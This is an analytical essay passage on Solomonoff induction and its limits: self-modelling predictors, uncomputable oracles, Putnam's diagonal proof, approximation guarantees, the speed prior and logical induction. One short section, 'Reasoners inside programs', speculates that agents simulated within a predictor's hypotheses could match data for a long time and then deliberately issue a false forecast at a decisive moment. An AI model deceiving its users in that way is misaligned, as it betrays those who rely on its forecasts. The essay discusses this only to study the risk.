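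The difference matters to an agent that has to act. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent chooses a reward of 1 or 2 in every round. The first round's reward is weighted by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on. Each time the agent chooses 2, the game has an even chance of stopping before the reward arrives.

| What a stop means | Value of always choosing 1 | Value of always choosing 2 |
|---|---|---|
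| Death, with no further reward | 1 | 2/3 |
| No forecast, so assume the lowest reward the game allows (1 per round) | 1 | 4/3 |

An agent avoids the risk if it interprets a stop in its predictions as death, but takes the risk if it interprets the stop as its own ignorance, even though it then assumes the worst about what it can't predict.

Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. A program may stop printing because it is stuck in an endless calculation, which is unrelated to any physical danger to the agent. Each new bit also eliminates every program that had already stopped, and Martin and colleagues found that an agent's confidence in its own survival grows over time. A ninety-year-old should not become more confident of surviving because they have already lived so long.

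### A simple world and a place in it

Solomonoff induction favors short programs that print one observer's data, so a program that simulates a whole world also needs code to find the observer and read off what she sees. Critics object that physicists look for simple laws, which is a different aim, and that the two aims can favor different theories.

Suppose the laws and starting state of a world take 1,000 bits, and finding the observer takes another 300. A second program produces the same observations directly, without simulating the rest of the world, and takes 1,250 bits. The second program's advantage is

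2^(−1250) / 2^(−1300) = 2^50,

or about a million billion to one. If only the laws counted, the lawful world would win by 2^250 to one.

A figure of 300 bits is realistic. The observable universe has a volume of about 4 × 10^80 cubic metres and is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old, so a plain address for one cubic metre during one second takes about 326 bits. Some places have shorter descriptions, but there can't be many of them.

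The 1,250-bit program is harder to believe in. The observations may include the results of physics experiments, and a program that predicted all of them correctly without simulating much physics would probably be far longer. A more plausible rival is a smaller world with more complicated laws, in which the observer is easy to find.

The objection is mainly a problem for realists, because it hardly affects the forecasts. If the two programs ever disagree, the lawful world's program only has to predict 50 bits better to catch up, and a single webcam frame contains 66 million bits. If they never disagree, the odds between them make no difference to the forecasts, as with the photon beyond the horizon.

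The need for an address also weakens Blaine's claim that extra stars add nothing to the length of a description. A universe a thousand times larger may have equally short laws, but an address in it takes about ten more bits. When astronomers learned that our galaxy is one of perhaps a hundred billion, the observer's address grew by about 37 bits. Their photographs easily provided that much evidence, so Blaine's conclusion about Andromeda stands. The dispute about many worlds similarly involved the bits needed to specify a branch.

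### Copied observers

Copies of an observer offset part of the program length needed to locate her. Suppose one world contains a single observer, and another, with equally short laws, contains 1,024 observers with exactly her experiences. Locating any particular observer in either world takes 300 bits. Then 1,024 programs simulate the second world and print her data. Their weights add up, so the second world gets 1,024 times the weight of the first. Before looking at any other evidence, the observer should be almost certain that she has copies. Philosophers disagree about whether the number of observers alone should count for so much.

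The result changes if some copies are easier to find than others. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and they erase her memory of the first waking, so she can't tell the wakings apart. Some philosophers think that when she wakes, she should give heads a probability of one half, and others think one third.

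Some researchers apply Solomonoff's prior to such puzzles, often calling it the universal distribution. Suppose the first waking after tails is as easy to specify as the only waking after heads, while the second takes c more bits. The odds of tails to heads are then

(1 + 2^(−c)) : 1.

If c is zero, the odds are 2 to 1 against heads, so heads has probability one third. If c is ten, the odds are nearly even and heads has probability almost one half. The answer therefore depends on how many bits it takes to write "the second time", which depends on the universal machine.

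Copies may also go on to see different things. Suppose a million copies of a woman wake in numbered rooms, and only room 1,000,000 has a red door outside. On most ordinary machines, 1,000,000 has a shorter description than a number like 738,291, so the mixture gives her a better than one in a million chance of seeing the red door. If she regarded herself as one of a million physically identical people, she would see no reason to think room 1,000,000 more likely than any other. Here the preference for short programs conflicts with treating oneself as part of the world.

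### Reasoners inside programs

Some short programs may simulate worlds in which intelligent beings develop. Those beings could have their own aims and work out that people elsewhere rely on Solomonoff induction. If they could influence what their world's program prints, they might match the data for a long time and then give a false forecast when someone was about to act on it.

They could also save some of the bits needed for an address. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* points out that such beings can reason from the fact that someone is feeding the data to a Solomonoff predictor, but the predictor itself can't. They might therefore guess which data matter without spelling out the data's address.

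The argument is speculative, because nobody has found such a program or estimated its weight. The bound on extra loss would also limit the harm. If the program starts 50 bits ahead of an honest one, it loses its lead once its forecasts have added about 50 bits more loss. But a forecast that gives the truth a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds only ten bits, and one such forecast is enough to do serious harm if everything depends on it.

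For rules learned from data, this is a more worrying version of the difference between matching a rule and holding it. The program with the most weight might have matched the rule about reliable sources every time so far only because that served the purposes of someone inside it, and its record would look the same as that of a program in which the rule is permanent.

### Predictors that model themselves

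A variant of Solomonoff induction that could reason about its own place in the world might remove this advantage. The most direct approach has an agent predict its own actions along with its observations. Wyeth and Hutter call this variant joint AIXI and test it on a world that repeats each action as the next observation. Using a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, they prove that for some sequences of actions the predictor never fully learns this pattern. The bound on extra loss doesn't prevent this, because it limits only the total loss on actions and observations together.

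No program could generate those actions, because choosing them requires the predictor's forecasts. Normalising also removes the problem, at least for worlds that follow exact rules. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself.

A more thorough approach gives the programs access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that use the same device. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it will print 1 with probability above one half, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, and so would always answering no. But if the oracle chooses its answer by a fair coin flip, the program prints 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the definition allows the oracle to answer at random.

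*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to solve an old problem in game theory, in which each player must give some probability to the strategies the others really use, although those strategies depend on what the others expect of that player. The same method yields an agent with consistent beliefs about its own future choices. AIXI lacked such beliefs when it installed the faulty chip.

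Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, applies the idea to prediction alone. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor for a class of hypotheses can itself belong to that class, so other hypotheses can use its forecasts. For example, the rule that every second bit repeats the one before it makes no forecast for the other bits. Kusum fills those gaps with the predictor's own forecasts to make a complete hypothesis. The predictor's total loss can exceed that hypothesis's loss by at most a fixed number of bits. The two make the same forecasts in the gaps, so any difference in loss comes from the bits that the rule covers. The predictor therefore learns the rule, even if an opponent who knows its forecasts chooses all the other bits.

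Self-prediction also affects what an agent expects of others. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent. Two unrelated agents of 500 bits each take 1,000 bits to describe, but an agent and its copy take little more than 500. Shorter programs get more prior weight, so the prior favors universes in which others reason as the agent does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent facing an exact copy expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates. In a world of similar minds, the prior would therefore give some support to the rule of imagining oneself in another's place, and the agent wouldn't have to learn the rule entirely from data.

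Other researchers still have to assume what reflective oracles provide. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes an agent that learns which actions earn reward without simulating its environment, but the paper's guarantee requires the agent's hypotheses to include the truth about rewards under its own behavior. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a rival theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is also meant to place the reasoner inside the world it studies. Kosoy explains it in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022).

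A reflective oracle lets a predictor include its own calculations among the things it predicts. But nothing in the oracle's definition connects those calculations to a machine that an anvil could crush, so the predictor would still have to learn about anvils from cameras that go black. Wyeth and Hutter also note that the reflective version of AIXI still has unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how it would treat a chance to improve itself. As far as anyone knows, no physical object has unlimited computing power, so the rule that a reasoner is a physical part of the world is false of the ideal predictor, even though it is true of every reasoner that could use it.

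## Staying open to what no program can compute

Solomonoff induction can't simulate itself, because its hypotheses are programs and its forecasts are uncomputable. Similarly, if physics allowed a process that no program could reproduce or even assign the right probabilities to, no hypothesis in the mixture would describe it correctly, however much evidence came in. This seems to break a rule most careful people accept, that we should never permanently rule out a possibility we can describe.

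### The aliens' black box

In *is induction unformalizable?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2005) illustrates this worry with a story about aliens who tell us that some laws of physics are uncomputable. The aliens sell black boxes that solve the halting problem and answer one question an hour. They give us a free sample that we are not allowed to open.

The halting problem is to determine whether any given program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If one could, we could write another program that uses it to check whether it will itself stop, and then does the opposite. A box that could solve the halting problem would be very useful. For example, we could write a program that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture is true if and only if this program never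 stops, so we could use the box to settle it.

Suppose scientists test the box for years and never catch it in a mistake. Many people would start to believe the aliens. An agent using Solomonoff induction can't, because a program that predicted all the box's answers correctly would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. As the scientists work through the list of all programs, the probability the mixture gives to an endless run of correct answers shrinks to zero. In the 2010 LessWrong post *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, Dai concludes that an agent with this prior could never realise that the prior was wrong.

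But it isn't clear that people should believe the aliens either. In a reply to the original story, Finney (2005) asked how well anyone could test such a box, since a very good ordinary algorithm might pass for one. We can refute the answer that a program runs forever by seeing it stop, but we can't refute the answer that it stops, however long we wait.

A commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* suggested an impostor that classifies a program as stopping if there is a proof of this below some enormous length, and as running forever otherwise. Another commenter showed how to catch it with a program that searches all proofs below that length for one showing that the program itself stops. If it finds one, it runs forever, and otherwise it stops. As long as the proofs are sound, the search finds nothing and the program stops, so the impostor's answer is wrong. But the search would take longer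 than the universe is likely to last, so nobody would see the mistake.

The impostor is a computable hypothesis, and its program can be short because some enormous numbers have short descriptions. The mixture could therefore come to predict the box's answers to nearly every question people thought of asking, but it would never lead to the conclusion that the box was right about all the others.

### Believers as hypotheses

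When Dai (2009) raised the problem again in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, Yudkowsky replied that Solomonoff's formula "isn't trying to assume the universe is computable" but is meant to forecast as well as any computable method, including the methods of people who think the universe is uncomputable. If a program can imitate the forecasts of a scientist who believes the aliens, the bound on the formula's extra loss also holds relative to her forecasts.

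Suppose she assigns 99% probability to each of the box's testable claims. She loses 0.0145 bits whenever a test agrees with the box, while someone who treats the answers as coin flips loses 1 bit. If her program is 500 bits longer, it catches up after 508 successful tests, or about three weeks at one question an hour. Her program only has to read the box's answer and predict that the test will agree, which doesn't require solving the halting problem.

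Dai accepted that a computable person couldn't beat Solomonoff induction at forecasting, but asked what would happen if someone used the box to think uncomputable thoughts. I think the bound covers this person too, as long as the predictor also sees the box's answers. The rest of her reasoning is still a program that takes those answers as data. If only she can see them, she may well forecast better, as would anyone with private information.

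### Learning from uncomputable digits

This reply assumes that the mixture can learn to rely on a source whose output it can't predict. People have disputed that, often using Chaitin's constant, which is the probability that a program stops if coin flips choose its code. No program can predict the constant's binary digits any better than coin flips, yet anyone who knew the first 1,000 of them could work out which programs of up to 1,000 bits ever stop.

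In a 2011 discussion of *polarized gamma rays and manifest infinity*, the commenter rwallace imagined that the aliens sell us a sheet of paper with the first 1,000 digits. We verify a few right away and a few more over the next generations. According to rwallace, Solomonoff induction will give the next digit only a 50% chance of being correct, however many we verify.

That would be true if the predictor had to produce the digits itself, but they are already on the sheet. A program that copies them can predict the result of each check. If it needs 30 more bits of code than a program that guesses, the two have equal weight after 30 verified digits, and after 40 the copying program has 1,024 times the weight of the guessing one.

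The same disagreement came up in a later forum discussion about an orb in space that emits the digits. One participant thought the predictor would treat the orb's past usefulness as a coincidence. Another described a program that treats the digits as random when predicting the orb and as reliable when predicting anything else. For example, if two orbs emit the same digits, the predictor can never predict the first orb but can learn to predict the second from it. The first participant partly agreed, but doubted that answers to the halting problem would help much with forecasting physical events, since knowing that a program stops doesn't mean knowing when.

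The bound limits only the total extra loss, so it doesn't quite settle the matter. Suppose the odd bits come from the first orb, and each even bit repeats the one before it. If the mixture does better than guessing on the odd bits, it can lose that much more on the even bits without exceeding the bound. When the odd bits are coin flips, no predictor can beat guessing on average, so the expected loss on the even bits is at most the length of a program that guesses the odd bits and copies the even ones. The loss on the even bits might be larger if someone chose the odd bits to exploit the predictor.

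Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, remark that any child would quickly learn that each even bit repeats the odd bit before it. They prove that the normalised predictor learns this pattern too, whatever the odd bits are, in that its error on the even bits tends to zero. It also learns any other computable pattern among otherwise arbitrary bits. The unnormalised predictor can fail even on repeated bits, because of its silent programs.

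Their proof depended on another group's unpublished result. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) derived explicit bounds on the errors for a slightly narrower class of patterns. The sum of the squared errors is always finite, but the sum of the errors can be infinite, even for repeated bits.

An infinite sum matters because, as with Laplace's rule and the ravens, an endless run without exceptions can have probability zero even though the chance of an exception next time keeps shrinking. Bauwens and Kuznetsov imagine two people who forecast sunrises. One sees only the sunrises and some random noise, and becomes sure that the sun will always rise. The other also gets a daily message from an unexplained black box, and may become almost certain that the sun will someday fail to rise, without ever becoming almost certain that this will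 happen the next day.

The problem arises only if the box's messages are uncomputable, and any computable random process has zero probability of producing a sequence that causes it. The problem disappears if the programs receive the messages as inputs they don't have to predict. So the predictor can learn to use uncomputable digits, although its confidence may grow more slowly than a believer's.

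### Bets without probabilities

Dai's better counterexample is a betting game. It uses the Busy Beaver number BB(n), the largest number of 1s that a machine with n internal states can print before stopping. BB(n) grows faster than any function a program can compute. The sequence in the game has BB(1) ones, then a zero, then BB(2) ones, a zero, BB(4) ones, a zero, and so on. In each round, a bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0, while a bet on 1 pays 1/2^100 whatever the next bit is.

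Someone who knows how the sequence works will always bet on 1 after the first few rounds, because the next 0 is too far away to be worth waiting for. An agent that uses Solomonoff's forecasts bets on 0 whenever its probability is above 1/2^100. After a run of N ones, "the next run will have exactly 2N ones" has a short program, so the agent bets on 0 after those 2N ones and loses. It makes similar mistakes at other easily described points in every later run. When the 0 does come, its position is too complicated for the agent to have bet on it. The agent loses very little with each mistake, but there is no limit to how many it makes.

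The bound on extra loss still holds, because it compares forecasts and the person in this game never makes one. She only has to prove that one policy pays more than another. Commenters on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* objected that she has an unfair advantage because she knows where the sequence comes from. Dai answered that people usually defend Solomonoff induction by claiming it can match every computable agent, including well-informed ones, and that this claim is false here. I think Dai is right about this, though the example is too artificial to show that the failure would often matter.

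### Putnam's proof

Dai had also proposed a game in which a being with unlimited powers simulates the predictor and always supplies the bit the predictor rates less likely. Yudkowsky answered that the predictor's forecasts would move towards 50%, so it would lose only a limited amount more than a fair coin would. The same trick does far more damage to a computable predictor. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used it in 1963 against Carnap's inductive logic.

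Putnam thought that a universal method of prediction should eventually learn every computable pattern, and that it should itself be computable. As Sterkenburg presents the proof, no method can do both:

1. Take any computable predictor and ask for its first forecast. The probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to 1, so at least one of them is one half or less. Write down that bit, choosing 0 if they are equal.
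2. Show the predictor that bit, ask for its next forecast and choose the next bit in the same way.
3. Continue forever. Each step only requires running the predictor, so a program can generate the whole sequence.
4. The predictor gives every bit a probability of at most one half, so it loses at least 1 bit per observation. It never learns the sequence, while the program that generates the sequence loses nothing.

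(A program can't always tell whether a probability is exactly one half. But it can calculate both probabilities to within 0.005 and choose the smaller, which keeps the chosen bit's probability at or below 0.51.)

Laplace's rule of succession is a computable predictor, so we can try the proof on it.

| Bits so far | Laplace's probability of a 1 | Bit chosen | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
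| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1.58 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 | 1.32 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 01010 | 3/7 | 1 | 1.22 |

The sequence that defeats Laplace's rule is the one from the toy case in the first section. The rule loses 7.13 bits on it, while the program "alternate" loses none. A more sophisticated predictor would learn to alternate, but the proof would produce a more complicated sequence that defeats it.

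### Approaching the answer from below

A mixture of all computable predictors would learn every computable pattern, so by Putnam's proof it can't be computable. One obstacle is that no program can list exactly the predictors that always give an answer. Solomonoff and Levin avoided this by also including programs that may never give an answer.

Computer scientists avoid another contradiction in a similar way. Suppose a program could list all the computable functions that always return a number. We could define a function that takes a number n, runs the nth function on n and adds 1. This function would belong on the list, because it would be computable and always return a number, but it would differ from every function there. The contradiction disappears if the list may include functions that sometimes give no answer, because there may then be nothing to add 1 to.

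For probabilities, the corresponding idea is semi-computability. A quantity is semi-computable if a program can print better and better estimates that approach it from below, even if it can never determine how close they are. M(x) is semi-computable because we can run all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and raise our estimate whenever we find another program that fits x. The mixture covers every hypothesis whose probabilities are semi-computable and is itself one of these hypotheses, so it seems to satisfy both of Putnam's demands if we replace "computable" with "semi-computable".

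But a forecast is a ratio, M(x1)/(M(x0) + M(x1)), so it can go up or down even though the estimates of M(x0) and M(x1) only rise. Suppose the current estimates are 0.02 for M(x1) and 0.01 for M(x0), which makes the probability of a 1 about 67%. If the estimate for M(x0) later rises to 0.06, that probability falls to 25%.

Sterkenburg proves that no program can approach the predictor's forecasts from below. Suppose one could. We feed the predictor 1s until some estimate shows that it gives another 1 a probability above one half. This must happen eventually, because an endless row of 1s is computable and the predictor learns it. Then we add a 0 and repeat the process forever. A program can generate this sequence, so the predictor should learn it. But before every 0 it gave a 1 a probability above one half, which is a contradiction.

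The forecasts are only limit-computable, meaning that a program's estimates eventually settle on the right value, but they may move in either direction first, and nobody can tell when they have settled. If we admitted all limit-computable predictors, Putnam's proof would work again with an oracle that solves the halting problem. Sterkenburg shows that the same happens at every higher level. Kusum notes that the difficulty remains for any oracle with fixed answers, unlike a reflective one.

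Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal method of prediction. Defenders of Solomonoff induction can reply that an ideal doesn't have to be computable, but then they can't recommend it as the best method available to us, because we can't compute it.

### No final language

If programs are too narrow a class of hypotheses, we might replace them with descriptions in a logical language, again giving shorter ones more weight. This language can define things that no program can compute, so "this box always answers halting questions correctly" would get some weight. In the 2012 post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai argues that the same problem would then arise for things the new language cannot define.

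The argument uses the logician Alfred Tarski's proof that no sufficiently rich and consistent language can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it could also express "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was not true. Suppose the aliens have a device that tells us whether any given sentence in our language is true. Our language can't describe what the device does, so the new prior gives zero probability to the hypothesis that it works. We can move to a richer language that defines truth for the old one, but the aliens may have a device for that language as well.

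One commenter replied that such a device is impossible, so zero is the right probability. If it could answer every question about the universe it belongs to, we could ask whether it was about to answer "no", and either answer would be wrong. Dai responded that the device judges only sentences in a weaker language, which can't describe a universe containing the device. We can therefore imagine it without contradiction.

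Dai has another argument based on Berry's paradox. "The smallest number that nobody can describe in under twenty words" seems to describe that number in eleven. Similarly, any prior P gives some objects a tiny probability, and we can use P itself to describe one of them briefly. Let a rival prior give

- 1/3 to the first object with a probability below 10^(−10) under P,
- 1/9 to the first with a probability below 10^(−100), and
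- 1/27 to the first with a probability below 10^(−1000),

continuing in this way and sharing out what is left in proportion to P. If the third object turns up, P loses at least 3,317 bits more than its rival. Later objects make the gap as large as we like, so P has no fixed bound on its extra loss. (Dai's version uses much larger numbers.) The argument works for every prior that we can define, including one built with a reflective oracle.

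A commenter on *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* objected that if every system has such a gap, the gap is no reason to prefer another system, and "at some point we have to just stop". This is a fair defence of using programs, but anyone who makes it also admits that we stopped for convenience and could have included more.

### Who notices the gap?

Dai thinks these cases show that people can recognize when a prior is too narrow, even though the agent using it can't, and that no existing formal theory of induction describes this ability. This might suggest that we judge formalisms by a standard that none of them fully captures.

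Finding the gaps doesn't take any uncomputable ability, though. A program can follow Putnam's proof to defeat any computable predictor we give it. It can also write "this box solves the halting problem" and derive consequences from that. If human brains are computable, Solomonoff induction already includes programs that imitate everything we say about uncomputable worlds.

When we find a gap in our list of hypotheses, we add to the list. Solomonoff induction can imitate us without doing this, because the list of programs in its mixture never changes. Some of those programs may predict that a philosopher will announce a wider prior, and they may gain weight when she does, but the mixture keeps using the old prior. The philosopher is willing to revise whichever formalism she has, rather than relying on a larger one, because Dai's argument would apply to that too.

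Solomonoff induction literally obeys the rule to give some weight to every possibility a reasoner can describe, because it gives some weight to everything a program can express. We notice the possibilities it leaves out only because our language is richer, and someone with a richer language than ours could notice what we leave out. These omissions are fairly harmless for forecasting, because the extra loss is bounded. When deciding what to believe, though, the useful rule is to extend one's language when it turns out to be too limited, and no fixed list of hypotheses can contain that rule.

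## Reasoning well with limited time

A person can have a rich enough language and the right hypotheses and still lack the time to work out what those hypotheses imply. So people have to give provisional odds to unproved mathematical claims, pick a few ideas to examine, and stop thinking when more thought is unlikely to be worth the effort. Solomonoff induction assumes unlimited computation and does none of this, so it is unclear whether it can guide people.

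### What unlimited computation makes unnecessary

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by 2. The conjecture had "quite a bit of evidence" behind it but no proof. When Yitang Zhang proved a weaker result about the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their probability that the conjecture is true. That seems reasonable, even though the conjecture is true or false as a matter of logic.

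Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow such odds. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because every statement implies every mathematical truth. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would do better to give a 7 a probability of 10%.

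In Solomonoff induction, data would count against assigning 10% to each digit of π. Suppose the observations are the digits of π in order. A program that gives each digit a probability of one tenth loses 3.32 bits per digit, while a program that calculates π loses nothing. If the second program is 100 bits longer, it outweighs the first after 31 digits. Later digits take longer to calculate, but this doesn't affect the weights.

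The mixture runs every program, so it doesn't need to choose which ideas to examine. It also calculates instantly, so it doesn't need a rule about when to stop. A person does, because thinking takes time. Suppose a woman has two job offers, and the better one is worth $10,000 more to her. An evening's thought would raise her chance of picking it from 80% to 85%, which is worth $500 on average. A second evening would raise it to 86%, which is worth another $100. If she values her evenings at $200 each, she should think for one evening and then decide.

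### The ideal as a guide

Defenders reply that people can learn from an ideal they will never reach. Sterkenburg compares Solomonoff's "gold standard" to what philosophers call ideal epistemology. Its norms are too demanding for any real reasoner to meet, but people can try to approximate them. For example, nobody's beliefs are all consistent, but anyone who finds a contradiction among them can remove it.

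Approximating Solomonoff induction seems just as straightforward. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, limit programs to L bits of code and s steps of running time:

M_{s,L}(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over programs p of at most L bits that print x within s steps.

A computer can work this out, and the result approaches M(x) as both limits grow.

But Solomonoff induction doesn't specify how to divide a limited number of steps among programs. With a trillion steps, we could run a million programs for a million steps each, or a billion programs for a thousand steps each. Solomonoff induction assumes unlimited computation, which would cover both, so its definition gives no reason to prefer one.

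The definition doesn't specify when to stop, either. As Sterkenburg points out, anyone who needs a forecast has to accept the current estimate at some point. If a program can decide when to do so, the whole method is computable and no longer learns every computable pattern; otherwise, the method still can't be computed.

### Neth's dilemma

Critics say that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary, and that nobody can use forecasts that no program can compute. Defenders answer the first objection by saying that people who start with different machines will almost surely come to agree as they see more data. They answer the second by saying that the forecasts can be approximated. Neth argued in 2023 that defenders can't give both answers at once.

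Putnam proved that every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence. Suppose Ann and Bob use different computable approximations of Solomonoff induction, and D is a sequence that Ann's fails to learn. Bob's approximation may include a program for D. If the observations follow D, Bob becomes almost certain of each bit before it arrives, while Ann never gives the right bit a probability of more than about one half. They never agree, even if they see the same data forever. Bob also fails to learn some other sequence, which Ann may learn.

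Neth uses a theorem that Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018. If one predictor gives some probability to a possibility that another rules out, it must also give some probability to the two moving towards complete disagreement as they share more evidence. Defenders of Solomonoff induction must therefore either use approximations, and lose the convergence that made the choice of machine look harmless, or keep convergence with a method that nobody can use.

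Ann and Bob could agree to use only approximations that rule out the same sequences. They would then converge, but only because they shared the same assumptions about the world, and Solomonoff induction was supposed to need no assumption beyond computability. Alternatively, each could say that their real beliefs are the uncomputable ones and that they use the approximation only to report them. Neth doubts that a physical being can have uncomputable beliefs, since everything it does depends on something computable.

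The dilemma is a serious problem for anyone who wants Solomonoff induction to be both objective and usable. It matters less to someone who wants good forecasts for the next thirty years and doesn't mind making some assumptions to get them.

### Every method is an approximation of something

Sterkenburg goes further and argues that the advice to "approximate the ideal" rules out almost nothing. He says that for any computable method, we can find a universal machine and a set of limits that make the method count as an approximation.

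Suppose a forecaster is always 90% sure that tomorrow's weather will be the opposite of today's. We can build a machine on which the one-bit code 0 runs this forecaster's method, and every other program starts with a 1 and a million 0s, followed by ordinary code. The machine is universal because it can still run any program. But if we limit programs to 1,000 bits, only the forecaster's method remains. Raising the limit past a million bits would bring in better programs, so this method does count as an early stage on the way to the ideal.

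This machine is ridiculous but, as with Occam's razor, the reason for rejecting it has to come from outside the theory. The mixture's main merit is that it learns every computable pattern. No approximation does that, whichever machine it uses, so this merit can't be a reason to prefer one approximation to another.

The best reply is to choose a sensible machine first and then measure how far a method falls short of the mixture on that machine. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows how this shortfall limits the method's extra error. Suppose the mixture generates the data, and let η be the method's average extra log loss in bits compared with the mixture, summed over all its forecasts. Then the method's extra squared error, averaged by prior weight over the processes that might generate the data, is at most 0.69η. If η is 0.01 bits, the average extra squared error is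 at most 0.0069.

The extra error in a single environment can still be very large. Suppose the mixture gives a certain opening string a probability of 2^(−30), or about one in a billion. An approximation could respond to that opening by guessing for the next ten million observations. This adds at most 10,000,000 × 2^(−30) bits to its average loss, less than a hundredth of a bit. But in an environment that always begins with that string, the approximation makes ten million useless forecasts, whereas the mixture would soon have learned the pattern. In general, the extra error in an environment with weight w can be about as large as η/w, and Li and Teng prove that no better guarantee is possible.

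Their results suggest that a designer should take a share of the training data from a kind of problem that matters. If that share is a tenth, the term η/w for that kind of problem becomes η/0.1, however rare it was under the original prior. This advice is more useful than "include as many hypotheses as possible", and following it would rule out the contrarian forecaster on any ordinary machine. But someone still has to decide which problems matter and which machine to use. Changing the machine can multiply η by up to 4^c, where c is the largest difference it makes to the length of any program, so a difference of only ten bits can multiply η by up to about a million.

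The guarantee is also limited in time, because real machines can meet its condition only up to some number of observations. A computable predictor that stayed within a fixed η forever would learn every computable pattern, which Putnam proved impossible.

### Charging for running time

Another response to limited time is to change the prior so that slow programs get less weight, as Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior does. Grau-Moya and colleagues list it among the approximations to Solomonoff induction. In a simple version, we divide each program's weight by the number of steps it takes, so doubling the running time halves the weight, just as adding one bit of code does.

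Suppose one theory takes 100 bits of code and 2^40 steps (about a trillion) to produce the data, while another takes 120 bits and 2^10 steps (about a thousand). Solomonoff induction favors the first by 2^20 to 1. With the penalty, which adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps, the totals are 140 and 130 bits, so the second leads by 2^10 to 1.

The penalty also makes the mixture computable. Together, the programs that take more than a million steps have at most a millionth of the total weight, so we can ignore them and know how large the error could be. We therefore know when to stop, although the remaining calculation is still enormous.

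What the new mixture can learn depends on how fast a program's running time grows. If a program takes n² steps to print n bits, its penalty after a million bits is 40 bits, which hardly matters. If it takes 2^n steps, the penalty is n bits, so predicting with the program is no better than guessing.

That would be a good result if nothing in the world took so long to calculate, but quantum mechanics may be a counterexample, as Blaine argued in Yudkowsky's dialogue. The penalty treats a theory's long running time as evidence that the theory is false. This is a poor reason to disbelieve a theory, though a good reason to examine it later.

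Levin used the same arithmetic only to decide what to examine. His search method gives every program a share of the available time equal to its weight. A 20-bit program that solves a problem in 1,000 steps therefore finishes after the search has run for about a billion steps, even if nobody knew beforehand which program to try. This is a rule for choosing among ideas, but it works only for problems whose solutions we can recognise. The order of the search also depends on the machine.

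### A market in unproved claims

Garrabrant and colleagues started from a limited reasoner rather than an ideal one. In their theory, logical induction, the reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day while a slow process proves theorems one by one. The aim is to give good odds on a statement long before it is proved.

The theory of logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 30% means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 30 cents. The traders are programs that work out their trades in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days the market has run. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible profits grow without limit.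 *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, defines a market as meeting the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. The paper also includes the theorem that some computable market meets this criterion.

The criterion produces sensible odds. For example, suppose the market prices "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for every large n. A trader can sell one share for each digit. It receives 20 cents each time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents. After 1,000 digits it has made about $100, and it can continue forever. If no trader can exploit the market, these prices must therefore fall towards 10 cents, unless some quick method predicts the digits better.

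Other trades don't depend on luck. Suppose a long-running program will print a single digit, and the market prices "it prints 0" and "it prints 1" at 60 cents each. A trader that sells both shares receives $1.20 and will owe at most $1, so it profits whatever the program prints. The market must therefore learn to give such statements probabilities that add up to at most 1, even before anyone has run the program.

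The algorithm that sets the prices includes more traders each day. It combines them into one large trader, then looks for prices at which that trader can't gain. A trader can specialise, for example by betting only on the digits of π, whereas the programs in Solomonoff's mixture have to forecast every bit.

Garrabrant and colleagues list seventeen properties people have wanted in a theory of reasoning about unproved claims. They designed the algorithm to have only two: a program can run it, and no efficient trader can exploit it. They then proved that ten others follow.

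| Rule for a limited reasoner | Standing in logical induction |
|---|---|
| Give a claim odds that match how often similar claims have been true | Derived |
| Make the odds of incompatible claims add up to at most 1, even before a proof | Derived |
| Don't be certain of a mathematical claim without a proof | Derived |
| Expect your later beliefs about a hard problem to be better than your present ones | Derived |
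| Become certain of a true general claim as you check more and more cases | Missing |
| Think about the questions that matter for a decision, and no longer than necessary | Missing |
| Credit a new theory for explaining old evidence | Unclear |

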